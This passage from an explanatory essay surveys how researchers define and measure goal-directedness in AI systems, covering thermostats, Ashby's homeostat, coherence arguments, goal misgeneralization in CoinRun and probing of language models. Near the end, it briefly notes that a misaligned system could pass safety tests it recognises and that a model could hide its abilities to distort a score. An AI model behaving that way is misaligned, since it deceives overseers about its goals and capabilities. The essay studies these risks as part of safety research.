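| Rock that happens to block a pipe | Not purposeful (inferred) | Not an agent |
| Target-seeking torpedo | Purposeful, and teleological because it uses feedback | Not an agent by itself (inferred) |
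| Thermostat | Teleological, with its heater (inferred) | Not an agent by itself, but an agent together with its creation process |
| Frozen policy | Teleological if it corrects its remaining error (inferred) | In general, not an agent |
| Training process | Teleological if it corrects a measured error (inferred) | An agent |

The two definitions exclude the rock for different reasons. Rosenblueth and colleagues require purposeful behaviour to be active, and the rock supplies no energy. Kenton and colleagues exclude it because, although it may be exactly the right size to reduce the flow, it would not have been larger if the pipe had been wider. The second reason is better, because a motor that happened to jam a plug into the pipe would supply plenty of energy and still be blocking the water by accident. Kenton and colleagues make a similar criticism of an earlier formal definition by Orseau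 and colleagues, which is based only on what a system actually does and so might count the rock as an agent.

The thermostat shows the main disagreement. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat keeps the heater on for longer, and the temperature recovers. This is ordinary negative feedback. But if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. The change makes *k* negative in the earlier calculation. If the room is 2 degrees too cold and *k* = −0.5, the next errors are 3, 4.5 and 6.75 degrees, and the thermostat keeps responding in the same way.

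Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with its creation process is one, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Under the 1943 definition, the change turns negative feedback into positive feedback, so the behaviour is no longer teleological even though the thermostat itself has not changed. The 1943 definition therefore applies to the thermostat, heater and room together. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, uses the same test but draws a milder conclusion, that a thermostat pursues its target temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed.

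The torpedo would do no better if someone reversed the connection to its rudder. It can follow a ship that changes course when the rudder is connected correctly, but with the connection reversed it would keep turning away from the ship.

A frozen policy is a trained policy whose parameters no longer change. A cleaning robot with a frozen policy might use its camera to steer back to its charging dock. Its behaviour is teleological in the 1943 sense because it reduces the remaining distance as it steers. If someone swaps the wires to its left and right wheels, it will probably miss the dock every time. Kenton and colleagues observe that most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the policy, would change their policy only if they were retrained. They therefore count the training process as the agent. The 1943 definition fits training less neatly, since a process that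 seeks ever more reward has no single final condition from which to measure an error.

Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Rosenblueth and Wiener had dismissed the designer's purposes as irrelevant. Including the creation process has a drawback for AI alignment. It shows what a system was designed or trained to do, but the dangerous case is a finished system that competently pursues something else.

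### Ashby's homeostat

The homeostat, an early cybernetic machine, could change its own settings, which a thermostat cannot do. Ashby built it from four connected units and described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Each unit has a pivoted magnet on top and sends out a current that depends on how far the magnet has turned. The currents push the other magnets. Depending on the settings, the magnets either return to the centre after a disturbance or move further from it. When a magnet turns about 45 degrees, a switch in its unit moves to a new position and changes the settings to values that Ashby took from a table of random numbers. The machine keeps switching until it reaches a stable combination. There are four switches with 25 positions each, which gives 390,625 possible combinations.

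In one test, the operator reversed the connection between a single unit's output and its input. The magnet moved further and further from its central position until the switch changed the setting, and the new setting happened to be stable. After a second reversal, three settings failed before the fourth worked. Ashby compared this with an automatic pilot whose connection to the ailerons, the flaps that control roll, is reversed. The automatic pilot would keep making the roll worse. A homeostat in its place would do the same at first, but once the roll became extreme, it would change its settings until the plane levelled out, provided there was enough height left for the failed attempts.

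Ashby compared the machine's reversal to a rat learning to find food down the left fork of a maze after it had learned to find it down the right. This closely resembles the mouse and cheese example in "Discovering Agents", although "Discovering Agents" cites a later book by Ashby. The homeostat brings cybernetics considerably closer to the 2022 definition. It does less to bring the 1943 paper closer, because that paper's torpedo corrects its course but never changes how it makes corrections.

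The homeostat would probably still fail the strict form of the 2022 test. It stops at the first stable setting instead of searching for the best one, and which setting it finds depends on where the switches happened to be. Also, if someone disconnects a unit's output and holds its magnet far from the centre, the switch will keep moving even though no setting can make any difference, whereas an ideal agent would stop adjusting. But a hungry rat might well keep trying too, which suggests that the strict test is too demanding for anything that learns by trial and error.

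The homeostat also has no model of its surroundings. Levine argues that an agent would need such a model to keep succeeding when someone rewired its surroundings, and cites a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Ashby's machine does not contradict the theorem, which applies to agents that are informed of each change and respond with a nearly optimal policy. The homeostat receives no such information and has to fail before it changes anything.

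### Policies that adapt within a conversation

The verdict that frozen policies aren't agents is less certain for language models. Their parameters normally stay fixed during use, but their input includes the conversation so far, so something a user writes early on can affect everything the model does afterwards. *Discovering Agents* leaves room for this by saying only that a learned policy "in general" won't be an agent. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) notes that language models can adapt in this way even when they have learned purely by imitation. It also examines whether an agent that has only read about experiments could carry out new ones and use what it found.

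In *Agency from a causal perspective* (2023), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote "Discovering Agents", treat adaptation as a matter of degree, which one could measure by how quickly and how well a system adjusts. They use Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. They think language models probably belong in the last and highest group, partly because people can teach them some things in the prompt.

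Suppose a user tells a file-managing model that the "archive" command now deletes files, and the model starts copying them to another folder instead. Its policy has changed, in order to preserve the files, if "policy" means its way of handling files, but not if it means the rule that maps the whole conversation to the next action, since that rule has only received a new input. The same ambiguity applies to the tic-tac-toe program, because its code stays the same when someone gives it the new rule.

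The second description suits the 2022 definition better. The test is whether a system would act differently if it had learned that its actions had different effects, and it shouldn't matter whether that information is stored in the parameters or in the conversation. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards, and classify its choice as a decision. A language model that adjusts to the results of its own actions during a conversation does something similar.

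Frozen parameters don't by themselves rule out agency as "Discovering Agents" (2022) defines it. An experimenter could swap the effects of two commands without telling the model, and test whether it changes its behavior based on the results. Success would still be limited evidence, since the adaptation may disappear when the conversation ends and may not extend to other changes.

### The choice of variables

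Kenton and colleagues admit that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on which variables the modeller includes. Their example has three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the correctness of its readings. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility, because the designer would have drawn a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. None of these choices of variables is unreasonable, but the thermometer's role changes with them.

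Even the number of agents the method finds can depend on how detailed the model is. In an actor–critic system, one component chooses actions and another estimates how much reward they will bring. The method finds two agents with different utilities in a detailed model of this system, but only one in a coarser model. In the discussion of a forum post about the paper, a member of Kenton's team expected such changes in detail to leave at least some agency present, but had no results to show this. "Discovering Agents" says more cautiously that the level of detail may affect whether the method finds any agents.

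A reader of the same post objected that the method can't begin until someone decides what counts as a policy, and asked whether a spinal reflex counts as one. The author replied that a reflex reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat inherits its agency from the people who designed it. The author also hoped to define "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

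This dependence on the modeller resembles the phrase "may be interpreted" in the 1943 paper, but it leaves less freedom because the modeller chooses only the variables. The results of interventions then determine the labels. If a rock rolled into a pipe by accident, the method will not label its size a decision, because the size does not respond to the width of the pipe. If a plumber picked the rock to fit, and would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, the method could label its size a decision.

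## What behaviour can and cannot show about an AI system's goals

A modeller who can choose the variables freely can make almost any system look as if it has a goal. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* gives a simple construction that does this for every possible policy. Shah was responding to an argument about superintelligent AI. According to coherence arguments, anyone whose choices do not maximise the expected value of some utility function is following a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. People could not expect to catch a much smarter system in such a mistake, because the system could catch it too. So a superintelligent system should look like an expected utility maximiser, and many people consider such maximisers dangerous.

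Shah replied that every system looks like one. Take any policy, and write *h* for everything that has happened so far and *a* for an action. Then define

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy would take action *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A policy perfectly maximises a utility function U that gives 1 for each action the policy takes and less for any other action. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that this robot is not trying to twitch for as long as possible. Shah agrees that a robot with that goal would be dangerous, but this one just twitches, and U gives it the maximum score for whatever it does. U is useless for prediction because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the robot will do. Taylor similarly complained that the 1943 definition of purpose admits too much.

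Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts the construction but thinks people draw too much from it. A behaviour can be possible for a coherent system and still be unlikely. A system can also look coherent from outside while its actual preferences conflict. Grace imagines an assistant bot that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for less than it had at $5. An observer can always say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence. But if it really wants good memberships and money, and weighs them inconsistently, then both the bot and its makers have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Grace expects such corrections to make a system's existing preferences less conflicted, so that it pursues them more forcefully.

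This is plausible for systems that already have preferences. Grace concedes that coherence arguments may not apply to a system with nothing like preferences, and that the pressure has not made humans coherent. The reply also depends on facts that may not show in behaviour. In another of Grace's examples, two couples sit in parked cars, one because they are happy there and the other because they cannot agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. An observer watching the cars could not tell the couples apart until one car drove off.

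### Scoring a goal by its predictions

One way to exclude goals like the twitching robot's is to ask how much a proposed goal helps an observer predict behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues turned this into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. They start with a candidate utility function. For each average level of success that some policy could reach, they find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of predictions, from a system that perfectly avoids the goal, through one that acts at random, to one that perfectly pursues it. They choose the prediction that best fits the system's behaviour and compare it with a blind guess:

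score = average log-probability of the actions under the best prediction − average log-probability under a blind guess.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8 and a move away 0.2. The natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then, on average, 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, so the first mouse scores little more than a quarter of the maximum.

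A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because we can predict its movements just as well from where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

MacDermott and colleagues avoid Shah's construction by leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. The mouse's utility, for example, depends only on whether it gets the cheese. If utility could depend on the actions themselves, every policy that never acts at random would get the maximum score for goal-directedness. For the same reason, scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. But leaving out a variable that matters to the system's goal makes the score misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as evidence relative to a chosen set of variables, and say that finding no such evidence doesn't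 necessarily mean the system isn't goal-directed.

That answers one objection from Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They observe that without cheese in the grid, a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. Both mice score zero, which is reasonable if the score measures evidence, since a mouse in an empty grid has no chance to show what it wants.

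A harder problem is that the goal that best predicts an agent's behaviour may not be the goal it has. In a small experiment, MacDermott and colleagues had an agent cross a grid of 4 by 10 squares towards a goal region, beside a cliff and in a wind that sometimes blew it off course. As they widened the region from one square to four, the score for the true goal fell, because more policies would have done well at it. The score stayed high when they instead searched for the best-fitting utility function. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so the narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than its true goal did.

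### Goals that match in training

Two different goals can also fit the same behaviour in training but lead to different behaviour afterwards. In a well-known example from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding the obstacles on the way.

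In the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the end" fit the agent's moves equally well, so maximum entropy goal-directedness would give them the same score. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that interventions like those in "Discovering Agents" might separate true goals, which keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, from spurious ones that only happened to fit.

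Moving the coin is an intervention of this kind, but the result still has two explanations. The agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may have been trying to get the coin and failed to recognise it in an unfamiliar place. Bellot and colleagues (2025) studied this sort of problem mathematically. Arghal and colleagues summarise the work as proving that two things strictly limit what anyone can infer about an agent's goals from its behaviour: differences between the agent's internal model and the world, and shifts to conditions outside those already observed.

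Behaviour can reveal a lot about what a system has learned. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that any agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes must have learned at least an approximate causal model of its surroundings. They show how an observer could reconstruct this model from the points at which changing conditions make the agent switch from one choice to another.

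In an invented example, a forecaster bets each day on rain or dry weather and gets one point for being right. An experimenter announces that a machine will keep a certain fraction of days dry, whatever the weather would have been. As the fraction rises, the forecaster switches its bet from rain to dry at 0.375. Rain and dry weather must seem equally likely to the forecaster at that point, so 0.625 × *p* = 0.5, where *p* is its estimate of the chance of rain without the machine. This gives *p* = 0.8.

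This calculation requires knowing the forecaster's payoffs, and Richens and Everitt likewise assume that the observer knows the utility function. If the forecaster got two points for correctly predicting rain and one for dry weather, it would switch when the chance of rain fell to one third. The same switch at 0.375 would mean that *p* is about 0.53. So one switch fits several combinations of belief and goal. The experimenter could tell these combinations apart by making it rain on all the remaining days, so that the odds no longer depended on *p*, but only if the forecaster believed the announcement.

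The theorem does not cover tasks in which the agent's action changes the surroundings its success depends on, such as walking to a coin. It gives some reason to expect a causal model inside a highly adaptable system, but an observer cannot learn from it what the system uses the model for.

Experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal under strong enough assumptions. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result that applies when the observer can design new environments and the agent sees everything relevant, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. They think language model agents are unlikely to meet these conditions. They add that a system with a misaligned goal might behave well because doing so is useful to it. More tests of the same kind would not help much in that case, because a system that recognised the tests could pass them all.

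### Failure and ability

A mouse that misses the cheese may not want it, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, argue that earlier measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, confuse the two. Their team, which included Shah, defines goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal:

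goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (full-ability score − random score).

In a made-up example, a model builds towers that average 15 cm. Random stacking would give 13 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. Its score is (15 − 13) ÷ (17 − 13) = 0.5. A weaker model that could manage only 15 cm at its best would score a perfect 1 for the same towers.

The full-ability score is the difficult number to find. In one task, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the models only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used the errors from that test to simulate how tall the towers would be if the model measured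 equally well during the building task.

Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third also required the model to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the model's choice and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. The last task combined all of this with noisy measurement.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three from Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 series, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on this measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Newer models have since replaced all eight, so the method is of more lasting interest than the ranking.

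The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it", but they were still well short of what its abilities allowed.

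This looks like a lack of effort, but a model might also lack the ability to combine the parts of a task, even if it can do each one. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although in three of the four tasks some needed a nudge to look beyond their first idea. Training may also have given the models competing goals, such as keeping answers short. A low score shows weak pursuit of the goal in the prompt, but the model may still be strongly pursuing another goal.

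The measure also depends on the model showing its full ability in the separate tests. If the model in the invented example hid its skill at measuring, so that its full-ability score appeared to be 15 cm, its goal-directedness score would rise from 0.5 to 1.

### Looking inside a model

Arghal and colleagues tested a model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with openly available weights, a text map of a square grid and asked it to reach a goal one move at a time. The model did worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or reflecting the map made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

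The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of the model's moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key, so the mistakes were not random. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An observer could not tell from the moves alone whether this was a second, weaker goal or a habit that interfered with the first.

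The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that recover information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid with about 70% accuracy. It was poor at finding walls, but even on the largest grids its predicted positions for the model and the goal were on average less than two squares off. Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned about the problem, compared with 25% for guessing. It recovered longer plans only occasionally. Its best accuracy for five moves in a row was 7%, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

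The maps recovered by the probe help to explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the recovered map. This suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid, which behaviour alone could not have shown. Some of the agreement must be chance, however, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal.

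A model's map can include the goal square even if the model does not have the goal of reaching it, because a model instructed to avoid that square would also need to represent it.

### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that neither behavioural nor internal methods measure goals objectively. Part of their argument is that a goal can be described more or less precisely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An experimenter can test whether the mouse also runs to cream cheese, but some finer distinction will always remain untested.

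Examining a system's internal workings does not remove the difficulty of identifying its goals. Different systems can pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the world outside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. A perfect reading of its brain would show that it was searching for something yellow, but not that its goal was cheese.

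Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. The result is weaker evidence against work like that of Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probes on the activity of a single network while it worked. Sorting data points into two groups is also a very weak example of having a goal.

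Their argument about description is stronger, but "not objective" is ambiguous. The score of 0.19 depends on someone's decision to count only cheese. Once people agree on the variables and the candidate goal, though, the mouse's behaviour determines the score, and anyone who calculates it will get the same answer. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in suitable settings, but they would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. That would avoid some disputes about description, but a simulation is still a behavioural test, and a system may act differently outside it.

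For safety, people usually only need to distinguish between descriptions of a goal that imply different behaviour in situations that matter. When behaviour fits two explanations, internal evidence can help decide between them. If a probe found that the CoinRun agent had registered the moved coin but ran past it anyway, failure to notice the coin would be a much less likely explanation.

Such a finding would still need a test of whether the agent uses the information. If a probe indicates that a model places the goal on the left, and the model uses that information, altering the internal activity to indicate the right should make the model go right. Arghal and colleagues tried a version of this in preliminary experiments, replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model had moved. Changing a single layer at the text positions where their probes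 had worked had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain other positions.
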